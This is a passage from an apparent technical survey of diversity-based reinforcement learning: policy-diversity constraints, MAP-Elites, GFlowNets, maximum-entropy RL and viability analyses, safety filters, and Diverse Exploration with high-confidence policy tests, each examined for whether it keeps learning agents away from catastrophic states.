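$J(\pi^i)$ is the expected return of policy $i$, $v^*$ is the best return, and $\alpha$ is the fraction of $v^*$ that every policy must reach. The vector $\psi^i$ is the average of the features of the states that policy $i$ visits, such as the positions and speeds of a robot's joints. The objective measures each policy's distance from its nearest neighbour, so adding near-copies doesn't increase it.

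During training, policy $i$ receives a bonus $\phi(s,a)\cdot(\psi^i - \psi^{j^*})$, where $\phi(s,a)$ holds the features of the current step and $j^*$ is the nearest other policy. The bonus rewards features that take the policy further from that neighbour. A Lagrange multiplier balances the bonus against the task reward, like the variable penalty in constrained reinforcement learning. In a second version, the designer chooses a target distance $\ell_0$, and the algorithm multiplies the bonus by $1-(\ell_i/\ell_0)^3$, where $\ell_i$ is the current distance to the nearest policy. The scaled bonus pushes policies apart when they are closer than $\ell_0$, falls to zero at $\ell_0$, and pulls them together when they are further apart.

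With $\alpha$ set to 0.9 and a reward for standing, a simulated walker learned ten policies, including standing on both legs, standing on either leg and stamping. When the researchers substantially changed the walker or its surroundings, the best of the ten received 1.5 to 2 times as much reward as a policy trained only on the task reward. To find the best one, they ran each policy ten times in the changed environment, for a total of 100 runs.

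The constraint provides policy-level safety, so it can still permit falls. If a successful run earns 100 and a fall earns 0, a policy that falls in one run out of ten averages 90, which meets the requirement at $\alpha = 0.9$. The constraint also does not restrict the early policies, which have not yet learned to earn that much.

### Populations and archives

Another approach keeps the policies in separate networks and stops them from becoming alike. Liu, Ramachandran and colleagues (2017), in *Stein Variational Policy Gradient*, define a probability distribution over the parameters $\theta$ of a policy network:

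$$q(\theta) \propto \exp\!\left(\frac{J(\theta)}{\tau}\right) q_0(\theta) .$$

$J(\theta)$ is the policy's expected return, and $q_0$ expresses any preference the designer has in advance. The temperature $\tau$ controls how much a difference in return matters. Suppose the ledge route returns −10, a policy that walks off the edge returns −100, and $q_0$ treats them equally. The second policy has about one eight-thousandth of the first one's weight at $\tau = 10$ and 41% at $\tau = 100$, and no temperature reduces its weight to zero.

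The algorithm represents the distribution with a set of $n$ policies and repeatedly moves each of them in the direction

$$\Delta\theta_i = \frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}\Big[\, k(\theta_j,\theta_i)\,\nabla_{\theta_j}\Big(\tfrac{1}{\tau}J(\theta_j) + \log q_0(\theta_j)\Big) + \nabla_{\theta_j}k(\theta_j,\theta_i)\Big] .$$

The function $k$ measures how close two sets of parameters are. The first term moves a policy towards higher returns, using what similar policies have learned, and the second pushes the policies apart. Without the second term, they would all converge to the nearest good solutions.

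Liu and colleagues trained 16 policies this way on simulated balancing tasks. On a double pendulum, with a basic learning algorithm, the best policy reached a return of −320, compared with −797 for the best of 16 policies trained independently and −892 for a single policy trained on the same total amount of data. These results support the claim that diversity improves exploration. But at a temperature of 100, the policies repelled one another too strongly to settle on good solutions, and near 0 they behaved like independent learners. *Learning Robot Policies from Sparse Success Signals* (2026) applies the method to robots.

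The repulsion acts on the networks' parameters, and different parameters don't guarantee different behaviour. *CAMEO* (Alami Chehboune, Llorente and colleagues, 2022) reports this problem with policies sampled one after another. Its basic algorithm randomly changes a policy's parameters, always keeps an improvement, and sometimes keeps a worse policy, depending on how much worse it is. On simple control tasks, many of the policies it kept had parameters that were nearly rescaled copies of one another.

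They also tested the algorithm on a grid with a cliff, similar to the ledge example. The basic version got stuck repeating one action. Every ordinary step carried the same penalty, so the agent learned something useful only when it fell into the pit or reached the goal. They then added a curiosity bonus for states that a prediction network had failed to predict. With the bonus, the algorithm found policies that reached the goal by various paths, some shorter and some further from the edge. These policies offer a choice of risk levels, but the algorithm had no way to identify the pit in advance while searching for them.

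Quality-diversity search, which comes from evolutionary computing, compares behaviour directly. *Discovering the Elite Hypervolume by Leveraging Interspecies Correlation* (Vassiliades and Mouret, 2018) describes its best-known algorithm, MAP-Elites. The designer chooses features of behaviour, such as a robot's speed and height, and the algorithm divides the range of possible behaviours into cells. It then tries many policies and stores the best one found for each cell in an archive. *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (2015) points out that this archive gives a robot a starting point when its usual behaviour stops working.

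Vassiliades and Mouret note that filling the cells takes a large number of trials. The best policy in a cell may also still be bad. If one feature were distance from the ledge and the designer included distances beyond the edge, the archive would keep the best policy found for each of those distances, even though all of them fall off. A designer who knows where the edge is can leave those cells out.

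### A robot that throws past an obstacle

An archive contains only policies already found. In *Behavioural Repertoire via Generative Adversarial Policy Networks*, Jegorova, Doncieux and Hospedales (2018) trained a network that generates policies, so that a robot could sample new ones as needed. The task was to throw a ball at a target with a Baxter robot's arm. Fifteen numbers describe a throw: the angles and speeds of seven joints at release, and the release time.

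The researchers first ran a quality-diversity search in a simulator and collected about 15,000 throws. They then trained a generator $G$, which turns random numbers $z$ and a target position $c$ into a throw. A discriminator $D$ learns at the same time to distinguish generated throws from those in the collection. The objective is

$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}\big[\log D(\pi,c)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[\log\big(1-D(G(z,c))\big)\big] + \lVert \hat c - c\rVert ,$$

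where $\pi$ is a throw from the collection and $D$ gives the probability that a throw came from there. The last term makes the generator predict where its own throw will land, $\hat c$, and penalises it when that differs from the target. After training, new random numbers produce new ways to hit the same target.

Jegorova and colleagues compared the generator with a simpler method that looks up a throw in the collection. Over ten simulated throws at each of 25 targets, the collection was more accurate but less varied than the generator. The generator's throws on the real robot gave results similar to those in simulation. When the researchers randomly blocked between 1% and 8% of the floor, the generator was much more likely than the collection to hit a target at least once in ten throws. The collection was slightly more likely to hit a target nine times, but it did so for only about a tenth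 of the targets.

In the final test, an obstacle stood between the robot and a basket, and every suitable throw in the collection hit it. The researchers drew ten throws from the generator and simulated them. Three cleared the obstacle and landed in the basket. The paper shows the real robot succeeding with two of those three.

The experiment shows that a generator can find alternatives when none of the original policies works. It doesn't show that a robot can learn safely, because both the training throws and the test that picked three throws and rejected seven took place in a simulator. The simulator contained the obstacle, so the danger was known before the real robot moved. The researchers also checked every generated movement for collisions between parts of the robot's own body before running it, although 98.4% of the movements avoided them.

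They also suggest that a robot unable to locate obstacles or plan around them could try varied throws until one works. If each throw had a 30% chance of clearing the obstacle, the robot would hit it a little more than twice, on average, before succeeding, which is acceptable when it is only throwing a ball.

### Sampling outcomes in proportion to reward

Jegorova's generator imitates a collection of policies that already work. A generative flow network, or GFlowNet, learns from the reward instead. Bengio, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *Flow Network based Generative Models for Non-Iterative Diverse Candidate Generation*, introduced it for designing molecules piece by piece. A standard learner tends to find one high-scoring molecule and keep producing it. But the score is only a rough prediction of how a molecule will perform in the laboratory, so chemists would rather test a varied batch.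 A GFlowNet aims to produce each finished outcome $x$ with probability

$$P(x) = \frac{R(x)}{\sum_{x'} R(x')} ,$$

where $R(x)$ is the outcome's reward.

The method works like water running through a network of pipes. Water enters at the starting state and leaves at the finished outcomes, with $R(x)$ units leaving at outcome $x$. At every state in between, the amount flowing in equals the amount flowing out:

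$$\sum_{(s,a)\to s'} F(s,a) = R(s') + \sum_{a'} F(s',a') ,$$

where $F(s,a)$ is the flow along action $a$ from state $s$, and $R(s')$ is zero for an unfinished molecule. The agent chooses each action in proportion to its flow. If 6 units reach a state and 4 leave through one action, the agent takes that action two times out of three.

Different sequences of actions can build the same molecule. Suppose two molecules have equal rewards, but one can be built in three ways and the other in only one. A method that counts every sequence separately produces the first molecule 75% of the time, while a GFlowNet adds up the flows that reach each molecule and produces both equally often.

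Sampling in proportion to reward can still produce mostly bad outcomes. Take one good outcome with a reward of 10 and 1,000 bad ones with a reward of 0.1 each. The bad outcomes have a total reward of 100, so their share of the samples is

$$\frac{1000 \times 0.1}{10 + 1000 \times 0.1} = \frac{100}{110} \approx 91\% .$$

An agent that maximised reward would choose the good outcome every time. Bengio and colleagues note that raising the reward to a power makes the sampling more selective. Squaring the reward in this example cuts the bad share to about 9%. With a million bad outcomes instead of a thousand, squaring leaves the bad share at 99%, so the right power depends on how many bad outcomes exist. The designer can't give bad outcomes a reward of zero, because the training objective uses logarithms and requires positive rewards. The designer can remove an outcome by forbidding the actions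 that lead to it, but must know which actions those are.

Training raises a further difficulty. Dall'Antonia, da Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Avoid What You Know*, give a loss that is now widely used:

$$\left(\log \frac{Z \, p_F}{p_B \, R(x)}\right)^2 .$$

For one sequence of actions ending in $x$, $p_F$ is the probability that the agent follows that sequence, $p_B$ is the share of the outcome's reward assigned to it, and $Z$ is a learned estimate of the total reward. Because the formula includes $R(x)$, the algorithm needs the reward of every outcome it trains on. The theory also requires the exploring policy to give every sequence a nonzero probability, which designers usually arrange by mixing in random actions, as in epsilon-greedy. The algorithm will therefore evaluate bad outcomes as well as good ones. This is harmless for molecules, because a program can compute the score without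 anyone making the molecule, but a robot that learns rewards from its environment has to fall to learn the reward of a fall.

A GFlowNet can keep returning to a few high-reward regions and miss others, even with random actions. Dall'Antonia and colleagues train a second GFlowNet to find high-reward outcomes that the first produces too rarely. On tasks such as designing peptides, this found varied, high-reward outcomes faster than earlier methods. Applying the approach to a robot would require more than a safer source of rewards, because the original formulation assumes that the effect of every action is certain and that the agent never returns to an earlier state.

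### Too little variety and too much

Training policies to be diverse can still produce similar ones. *Trajectory First* tested DOMiNO on simulated robot arms and found that its policies were often variations of one solution. In a maze with penalties for collisions, most of the ten policies took the same safe routes around the obstacles. When the task was to press a button, all the policies in a training run often used the same part of the arm. Starting from DIAYN's policies didn't help, because DIAYN's discriminator could tell those policies apart by arm movements through empty space that didn't affect the object.

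Penalties make the problem worse. Two good routes may pass on either side of an obstacle, and a policy that changes a little at a time can't get from one to the other because every route in between leads to a collision. When the researchers raised the collision penalty in the button task, DOMiNO's policies avoided collisions by not touching the button at all and earned almost no reward, much like the timid agent in Island Navigation.

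The proposed remedy first searches over whole trajectories. An evolutionary algorithm generates smooth movements, runs them and keeps a varied set that earns high rewards. A second stage then trains policies that reproduce those movements and can react to what happens during them. The method produced 1.5 times the diversity of the best alternative at similar task performance, and its policies still pressed the button under the higher penalty. But the search has to run candidate movements to score them. It gets past the barrier of collisions by trying movements on both sides of it, and nothing in the method stops some of them from colliding.

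Too much variety causes a different problem, which *Rethinking Policy Diversity in Ensemble Policy Gradient in Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* analyses. One leader policy and five followers share 24,576 copies of a simulated environment, and the leader learns from the followers' data as well as its own. Because a follower chooses actions with different probabilities, the algorithm gives each of its samples the weight

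$$w = \frac{\pi_L(a|s)}{\pi_F(a|s)} ,$$

where $\pi_L$ is the leader and $\pi_F$ the follower. The effective sample size, $(\sum w)^2 / \sum w^2$, measures how much the weighted data is worth. Four samples with equal weights count as four. Four samples with weights of 3.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 count as about 1.2, because almost all the information comes from one of them.

The more a follower differs from the leader, the more uneven the weights can become. The learning algorithm also cuts off extreme weights to keep training stable, which biases the leader's updates. To address these problems, the paper limits each follower's Kullback–Leibler divergence from the leader, which measures how much their action probabilities differ. A small bonus based on DIAYN's discriminator keeps the followers from becoming too similar to each other.

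On a task with a simulated robot hand, the effective sample size under an earlier leader-and-follower method was 2% of its maximum. With the limit on divergence, it was between 76% and 94%, depending on how strict the limit was. In a task where two arms turn an object, the average score rose from 5 to 35. But there was no significant improvement on two other manipulation tasks, and on simple walking tasks a method with broader exploration learned faster.

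The leader learns very little from a follower that has drifted too far. In a simulator, this only wastes computing time, but outside one, each of that follower's runs would also carry the full risk of a catastrophe.

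## Does rewarding varied behaviour keep an agent away from danger?

DIAYN and SMERL reward several policies for differing from one another. Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning instead rewards a single policy for acting unpredictably. The agent maximises its return plus a weight times its entropy:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[R] + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\,\mathcal{H}_t\Big] .$$

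Here $R$ is the return and $\mathcal{H}_t$ is the entropy of the agent's choice of action at step $t$. The entropy is 0 if the agent always takes the same action in that state, and $\ln 4$, or about 1.39, if it picks among four actions with equal probability. The weight $\alpha$, called the temperature, sets how much reward the agent will give up to act more randomly. The best policy takes each action with a probability proportional to $e^{q(s,a)/\alpha}$, where $q(s,a)$ is the action's value, including future entropy. If one action is worth 4 more than another, the agent takes it about 55 times as often at $\alpha = 1$, but only 2.7 times as often at $\alpha = 4$.

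According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the entropy term keeps policies random and stops them from settling on one behaviour too early. This helps exploration. The argument for safety is that an agent rewarded for randomness can earn more where more of its moves are safe. In the ledge grid, the agent can survive all four moves on open ground but only three beside the ledge. If it almost never makes the fatal move, its entropy beside the ledge is at most about $\ln 3$ (1.10), compared with $\ln 4$ (1.39) on open ground. Each step beside the ledge can therefore reduce its entropy reward by up to $0.29\alpha$, which gives it a reason to walk elsewhere.

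### How an agent's own randomness changes its route

With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, an epsilon-greedy agent on the ledge route falls on about 22% of its runs, while the long route costs 4 extra steps. If the long route carries no risk, and we ignore the steps that a fall saves, the long route is better when

$$0.22 \times \text{penalty} > 4 ,$$

which means a penalty above about 18. An agent that takes its own random steps into account will switch to the long route at that point. An agent that ignores them will stay beside the ledge however large the penalty is.

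The difference comes from how each algorithm values the next square when it updates its estimates. Suppose three of the four moves from a square beside the ledge are worth −10 and the other is worth −100, while all four moves from a square on open ground are worth −10.

| Learner | Value of the next square | Beside the ledge | Open ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | $\max_a q(s',a)$ | −10 | −10 |
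| Expected-SARSA, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ | $\sum_a \pi(a \mid s')\,q(s',a)$ | −12.25 | −10 |
| Maximum entropy, $\alpha = 1$ | $\alpha \ln \sum_a e^{q(s',a)/\alpha}$ | −8.90 | −8.61 |

Q-learning gives both squares the same value. Expected-SARSA gives the ledge square a lower value because an epsilon-greedy agent can't stop taking random steps, and some of them are fatal. The maximum-entropy learner can make the fatal step extremely unlikely, so it loses only the entropy from that step, but this is enough to make it prefer open ground too. If the fall were worth −1,000 instead of −100, Expected-SARSA would lower its value for the ledge square to −34.75, while the maximum-entropy value would stay at −8.90. Once a fall is bad enough, making it worse doesn't push the maximum-entropy agent further from the edge, but raising the temperature does.

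This assumes the agent already knows that a fall is worth −100, which it can learn only by falling or from prior safety information. A new agent may value all four moves equally, and the entropy bonus then makes all four equally likely. If the agent spends three steps beside the ledge, it has a 58% chance of falling. Rewarding randomness therefore makes an early fall more likely, even though it may later lead the agent to a safer route.

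### From robust returns to robust safety

The first proof that maximum-entropy learning protects against anything concerned the return. Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, imagined an adversary that changes how the environment behaves after training. They proved that

$$\min_{\tilde p \in \tilde{\mathcal P}} J(\pi; \tilde p, r) \;\ge\; \exp\big(J(\pi; p, \bar r) + \ln T\big) ,$$

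where $J$ is the maximum-entropy objective, $p$ is the environment used in training, $\tilde p$ is the adversary's altered version and $T$ is the number of steps. The left side is the worst result the adversary can cause. Training raises the right side, and with it the guaranteed minimum.

The adversary has a limited budget for changes, and the guarantee holds against a larger budget when the policy is more random. But the agent has to train on a pessimistic reward $\bar r$, which combines the logarithm of the original reward with a bonus for unpredictable transitions, and the original reward must be positive. The adversary may also use its whole budget on large changes in a few states. The result guarantees only a minimum return, which an agent can achieve while sometimes entering a catastrophic state.

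Eysenbach (2021) explains that a policy that adds noise to its own actions practises recovering from disturbances. In one test, researchers trained a simulated robot to push a puck to a goal, then put an obstacle in the way. The policy from standard training almost always hit the obstacle. The maximum-entropy policy had learned many routes and reached the goal in a large fraction of trials. In another test, the robot had to insert a peg into a hole that the researchers moved by up to 2 cm, choosing positions to make the robot fail. The maximum-entropy policy succeeded 95% of the time and the standard one almost never. The researchers tested these policies after training, not during exploration. If hitting the obstacle were catastrophic, reaching the goal in a large fraction of trials would not be enough.

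In *Viability of Future Actions*, Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues (2025) instead asked whether entropy keeps an agent out of failure states. They call a state viable if the agent can avoid failure forever from there, and an action viable if it keeps the agent in viable states. A car heading for a wall too fast to stop has not crashed yet, but its state is no longer viable. A policy is safe if it never reaches failure from any viable state. It is $\delta$-safe if, in every viable state, it gives each unviable action a probability of at most $\delta$.

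In a viable state $x$, a safe policy can choose only among viable actions, so its entropy has a ceiling:

$$\mathcal{H}(\pi(\cdot|x)) \le \ln(\text{number of viable actions in } x) .$$

This is the ledge argument in general form. The effect also reaches squares further from the edge. A square two rows away has four viable moves, but one of them leads to a square with only three, so the agent makes that move less often. Massiani and colleagues prove that the total entropy the best safe policy collects from any viable state never falls as $\alpha$ rises. They expect a policy with higher total entropy to cope better with noise in its actions. Their experiments support this, but they leave the proof to future work.

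### Why the penalty has to grow with the temperature

A learner doesn't know in advance which actions are viable, so the designer replaces the ban on unviable actions with a penalty $p$ for failure. Under the main theorem, for any positive temperature and any $\delta > 0$, any large enough penalty makes the best policy $\delta$-safe and arbitrarily close to the best safe policy.

The proof uses two bounds. The value of a viable action can't fall below a fixed level, however large the penalty, because the agent can follow a safe policy afterwards and never pay it. The value of an unviable action has an upper limit that falls in a straight line as the penalty rises. The probability of an unviable action is therefore at most

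$$\exp\!\left(\frac{u_1 - v_1}{\alpha} + u_2 - \frac{u_3\,p}{\alpha}\right) ,$$

where $u_1$, $u_2$, $u_3$ and $v_1$ are constants that depend on the environment. No finite penalty brings the probability to zero, because a maximum-entropy policy gives every action some chance. Without entropy, a large enough penalty does make the best policy completely safe. Massiani and colleagues solve the problem by switching off the randomness after training, so that the agent always takes its most likely action. Above a certain finite penalty, that policy is safe. The designer rewards varied behaviour during training and then deploys a policy with no variety in it.

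The higher the temperature $\alpha$, the larger the penalty needed to keep the agent from choosing a fatal move. If the penalty makes stepping off the ledge worth 18 less than a safe move, the agent makes the safe move 66 million times as often as the fatal one at $\alpha = 1$, but only about 9 times as often at $\alpha = 8$. The penalty also has to be larger if failure comes long after the fatal mistake, because discounting shrinks it. But a very large penalty can make a neural network's value estimates unstable.

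Massiani and colleagues first calculated the best policies for a small grid with three cliff squares in the bottom row and the goal along the right side. In a version with no moves into the cliff, the most likely path moved further from the edge as the temperature rose from 1 to 4 to 8. When entropy was the only reward, an agent starting on the left headed for the top-left corner instead of the goal.

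In the version without a fence, a high enough temperature overcame any fixed penalty. An agent that fell stayed in the cliff forever. All four actions had the same effect there, so it could act completely at random and collect the full entropy bonus on every later step. With the discount factor set to 0.95, that bonus adds up to about $28\alpha$. A trap where no choice matters is therefore attractive to an agent rewarded for acting randomly. Ending the run after a fall removes the bonus, which has the same effect as a larger penalty.

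They then trained agents on two simulated machines, ending each run when the agent failed. The first was a pendulum that started upright, and the agent earned more reward the closer the pendulum leaned to 40°. The motor was too weak to hold it at that angle, and going past 90° counted as a failure. Agents trained at higher temperatures kept the pendulum closer to upright. The researchers then switched off the trained policies' own randomness and added outside noise to their actions. With noise of up to half the motor's maximum torque, the pendulum avoided failure in 16% of runs after training at $\alpha = 0.1$, in 96% at $\alpha = 0.2$, and in all runs at $\alpha = 0.4$.

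The benefit was less reliable for the second machine, a one-legged hopping robot. With noise of up to half the maximum action, the success rate rose from 31% at $\alpha = 0.1$ to 92% at $\alpha = 0.8$. Results varied widely between training runs, and at $\alpha = 1$ the robot failed in 11% of runs even without noise. At high $\alpha$, some robots learned to stand still, which kept them safe but did not accomplish the task.

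All these figures describe finished policies. The agents trained without outside noise and could learn the penalty only by failing. The training curves show return and entropy, not the number of failures. Massiani and colleagues say that they study what happens after successful learning.

Experiments in *SafeExplorer* (2026) suggest that random actions can lead to more falls while an agent is still learning. The method lets a recovery policy take over when the main policy gets into trouble. The researchers retrained a simulated running robot with increasing amounts of noise in every action. It fell an average of 164 times with no noise, 388 times at a noise level of 0.10, and 1,659 times at 0.20. The counts varied widely between runs. The noise was also the same everywhere, whereas a maximum-entropy agent can act less randomly in places it has learned are dangerous.

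### When only a precise action will do

An agent that prefers to have many acceptable actions tends to avoid states where only one action works, even when that action is the best one available. Zhang, Chang and Gao (2025), in *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization*, show the problem with a small example. The agent chooses between two states and then picks a number from −1 to 1. In the good state, it earns 1 if the number is between −0.1 and 0.1, and loses 20 otherwise. In the bad state, it loses 1 whatever it picks. The best plan is to enter the good state and pick a number between −0.1 and 0.1.

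For a continuous range of actions, the entropy of an even spread over a width $w$ is $\ln w$. Ignoring discounting, at $\alpha = 1$ the two states are worth

$$1 + \ln 0.2 \approx -0.61 \quad\text{(good)}, \qquad -1 + \ln 2 \approx -0.31 \quad\text{(bad)} .$$

The maximum-entropy agent therefore chooses the bad state, and would choose the good one only at temperatures below about 0.87. More training doesn't help, because the bad state scores higher under this objective. Zhang and colleagues also prove that one can add states to any environment so that the best maximum-entropy policy performs as badly as the worst policy in the original, while the best ordinary policy keeps its full return.

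In the small example, a preference for varied behaviour makes the agent cautious: it gives up some reward but avoids the risk of losing 20. In several realistic control tasks, however, the same preference led to failure. Zhang and colleagues compared soft actor-critic (SAC), a widely used maximum-entropy algorithm, with proximal policy optimization (PPO), their standard for learning without an entropy objective. SAC did worse at steering a fast vehicle, flying a quadrotor and controlling a four-legged robot. When the vehicle was about to leave its path, only a small range of actions would bring it back. PPO braked and steered towards the path, while SAC steered further away because the states in that direction offered more entropy. The SAC quadrotor gave its rotors too little thrust and lost height.

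To check the explanation, Zhang and colleagues trained a second set of value estimates without entropy and had the agent use them wherever the two sets differed sharply. This corrected most of the mistakes on the vehicle and the quadrotor. They don't propose this as a practical method, because comparing the two sets across all actions is unrealistic in complex tasks.

Their results are consistent with those of Massiani and colleagues. A preference for having many options moves the agent away from danger beside its route if there is plenty of room elsewhere, as on the ledge grid. But if the agent is already in trouble and only hard braking will save it, the same preference can make it fail to brake hard.

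The entropy bonus did help SAC on other tasks. SAC got around a wall that trapped PPO, and it learned the hopping task faster. At one point in training, the SAC hopper leaned forward, a risky move that had a lower estimated value than steadier poses when entropy was left out, and this led to better rewards later. This result supports the claim that entropy improves exploration, but it is evidence against the claim that entropy keeps a learner safe, because the agent gained by taking a risk in a simulator where falling does no lasting harm.

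### Entropy inside a safety constraint

Other researchers use entropy only for exploration and add a separate mechanism for safety. In *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026), the agent maximises the usual entropy objective while a variable penalty enforces a limit on expected cost, as in constrained reinforcement learning.

Yang and Spaan (2023), in *CEM*, apply the same division to an agent that has no task yet and only needs to explore. Their method, Constrained Entropy Maximization, rewards the agent for visiting a wide spread of states, which is different from choosing varied actions. An agent that moves at random may never get far from its starting point. The method solves

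$$\max_\pi \; \mathcal{H}(\rho^\pi_T) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} c_t\Big] \le d ,$$

where $\rho^\pi_T$ is the distribution of states the agent visits over $T$ steps, $c_t$ is the cost at step $t$ and $d$ is the limit. The algorithm estimates the entropy from the distances between visited states and their near neighbours. A variable fine again enforces the limit.

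Yang and Spaan compared agents with and without a cost limit in five simulated environments, including two from Safety Gym. An agent that maximised the entropy of its visited states without a cost limit explored very well, but it entered unsafe areas and exceeded the limit. Agents that maximised the entropy of their actions under a cost limit ended up safe, but they explored poorly in three of the five environments. Only the combination of state entropy and a cost limit produced a final policy that explored widely and stayed within the limit. The safety therefore came from the cost limit, not from rewarding varied behaviour. Even the successful method is safe only at the level of the policy, because the limit applies to an average, and it learns about costs by incurring them.

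Yang and Spaan then used the exploration policies to guide new agents learning a task. A guide trained without a cost limit helped an agent earn rewards quickly, but didn't make it clearly safer than an agent learning from scratch. A guide that was safe but explored little kept its agent safe, but the agent learned the task worse than it would have alone. The guide trained with Constrained Entropy Maximization gave both fast learning and low costs. This is evidence about safety during learning, although the guide itself was trained in an earlier round that had its own costs. The comparison is also somewhat uneven, because the two safe guides could take over when the new agent started to act unsafely, and Yang and Spaan switched this feature off for the unsafe guide.

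Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Guardian*, separate the two jobs completely. Their learner maximises reward plus entropy and may propose any action. A rule supplied in advance, $g(s,a)$, marks each action in each state as allowed or forbidden. A filter replaces every forbidden proposal with the nearest allowed action before the agent acts:

$$a^{\text{exec}} = \arg\min_{a' :\, g(s,a') = 1} \lVert a' - a \rVert^2 .$$

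If the rule is correct, the agent can explore from its first step without taking a forbidden action. The algorithm also uses only allowed actions to estimate the value of future states. In tests on Atari games, this agent visited more varied states than agents with other safety methods and nearly matched an agent with no restrictions. In a test of trained agents near dangerous boundaries, it still committed violations, but the first came after a median of 9,634 steps, against 4,156 for the next-best method.

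The clearest evidence that the filter made the agent safe comes from a version that kept the filter but estimated future values from unfiltered actions. Partway through training, its value estimates became unstable and its game performance collapsed. It still went about as long before its first violation as the full system did, because the filter continued to correct its actions. None of the tests removed the entropy bonus, so they don't measure whether it affected safety.

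## Can an agent explore by rotating among policies that have been checked?

Guardian's filter works only if someone can say in advance which actions to forbid. When nobody can, an agent can instead check whole policies and run only those that pass. In *Diverse Exploration for Fast and Safe Policy Improvement*, by Andrew Cohen, Lei Yu and Robert Wright, the agent explores by switching among several policies that have passed a statistical test.

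The user supplies a starting policy, a minimum expected return $\rho_-$ and an accepted error rate $\delta$. The algorithm then tries to raise the return as far as it can within a fixed number of rounds. In every round $i$, the policy that acts must satisfy

$$\rho(\pi_i) \ge \rho_- \quad \text{with probability at least } 1-\delta ,$$

where $\rho(\pi_i)$ is its expected return. Cohen, Yu and Wright set $\delta$ to 0.05, which makes this a test at 95% confidence.

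### How the loop works

1. The agent runs all its approved policies about equally often and records which policy produced each trajectory. A fifth of the trajectories go into a training set and the rest into a test set.
2. From the returns in the test set, the algorithm calculates a 95% lower bound on how well the current policies perform. This becomes the new minimum, so the bar rises as the policies improve.
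3. The algorithm trains a batch of candidates. One learns from the whole training set. Each of the others learns from a random resample of it, in which some trajectories appear twice and others not at all, so the candidates come out slightly different. The algorithm then blends each candidate with an earlier policy, which makes it less novel and easier to approve.
4. Without running the candidates, the algorithm estimates their returns from the test set. It approves those whose 95% lower bound clears the bar.
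5. The approved candidates replace the old policies. If none passes, the agent keeps the policies it has.

The estimate in step 4 relies on importance sampling, which judges one policy by another's trajectories. It uses the same probability ratios as the leader-and-follower method, but multiplies them over a whole trajectory. Each trajectory $\tau$ with return $R(\tau)$ contributes

$$\hat\rho = R(\tau)\prod_{t=1}^{T} \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_t|s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t|s_t)} ,$$

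so a trajectory counts for more if the new policy is more likely to produce it. Suppose the old policy chooses evenly between two moves and the new one prefers the first with probability 0.8. Each step that uses the preferred move multiplies the weight by 1.6. Ten of them in a row give a weight of about 110, while ten of the other move give 0.0001. A few trajectories can therefore dominate the whole estimate.

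Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*, showed how much trouble this causes using 100,000 trajectories from Mountain Car, a standard test in which a weak car must rock back and forth to get out of a valley. Returns ran from 0 to 1 and the estimated mean was 0.191, but the largest weighted return was about 316. A textbook formula for the 95% lower bound gave −5.8 million. Thomas and colleagues capped the largest weighted returns and got a lower bound of 0.154, which is still valid because capping can only lower the mean.

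Diverse Exploration uses the ordinary t-test, which needs less data but assumes the average of the weighted returns follows a bell curve. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) calls an algorithm "semi-safe" when its guarantee depends on a reasonable but false assumption like this one.

### Why several policies make the test fairer

An estimate is more reliable when the new policy resembles the one that produced the data. If a single policy collects all the data, similar candidates get precise estimates and pass the check easily. An equally good but unfamiliar candidate fails because its estimate is noisy, which lowers its lower bound. The agent therefore ends up approving policies that are nearly the same as the one it already uses.

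Suppose there are two current policies, A and B, and two candidates, X and Y. X resembles A, and Y resembles B. Each candidate's estimate has a variance of 1 with data from the policy it resembles and 9 with data from the other.

| Source of the data | Variance for X | Variance for Y | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A only | 1 | 9 | 5 |
| B only | 9 | 1 | 5 |
| Half from each | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Splitting the data equally gives both candidates the same chance of passing the check, but it doesn't improve the estimates on average. Cohen, Yu and Wright prove that, in general, the average variance equals what the agent would expect if it picked one policy at random to collect all the data. They also prove that an equal split is the best choice in the worst case when the agent must collect its data before it knows which candidates it will test. Varied data then allow varied candidates to pass, and those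 candidates collect varied data in turn.

An agent can also get this benefit without rotation. *Efficient Multi-Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes how to design one behaviour policy to evaluate many others. If those policies are similar enough, the number of samples needed doesn't have to grow with the number of policies.

### Faster learning with the same test

The main experiment used a 4-by-4 grid where each step gives a reward of -1 and the agent can also move diagonally towards the goal. Diverse Exploration was compared with a single-policy version that ran the same loop and the same kind of test with only one candidate per round. Over 50 repetitions, with 40 trajectories per round, Diverse Exploration reached a final normalised return of 0.73, against 0.65 for the single-policy version. It took an average of 16 rounds to confirm an optimal policy, against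 22, which saved 240 trajectories. It confirmed an optimal policy in all 50 repetitions, while the single-policy version did so in 45.

Cohen, Yu and Wright also ran experiments on Mountain Car and on Acrobot, where the agent swings up a two-jointed arm. Each score below is the sum of the normalised returns over all of learning, so a method that improves sooner scores higher.

| Task | Single policy | Diverse Exploration | Gain |
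|---|---|---|---|
| Grid world | 604.970 | 675.562 | 11.7% |
| Mountain Car | 362.038 | 381.333 | 5.3% |
| Acrobot | 417.145 | 430.146 | 3.1% |

All three gains are statistically significant. The two smaller gains, in Mountain Car and Acrobot, came with less varied candidates, which were 90% old policy and 10% new, compared with only 30% old policy for the grid. Cohen, Yu and Wright expect the advantage to shrink as policies approach the optimum, because fewer good policies remain and they are more alike. In a corridor with the goal at one end, for example, good policies hardly vary.

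The algorithm wrongly approved policies well under 5% of the time in every experiment, which is good evidence that the test worked. But the single-policy version also had a test, and diversity only added speed. None of the three tasks has a catastrophic state, so a wrongly approved policy only wastes some steps.

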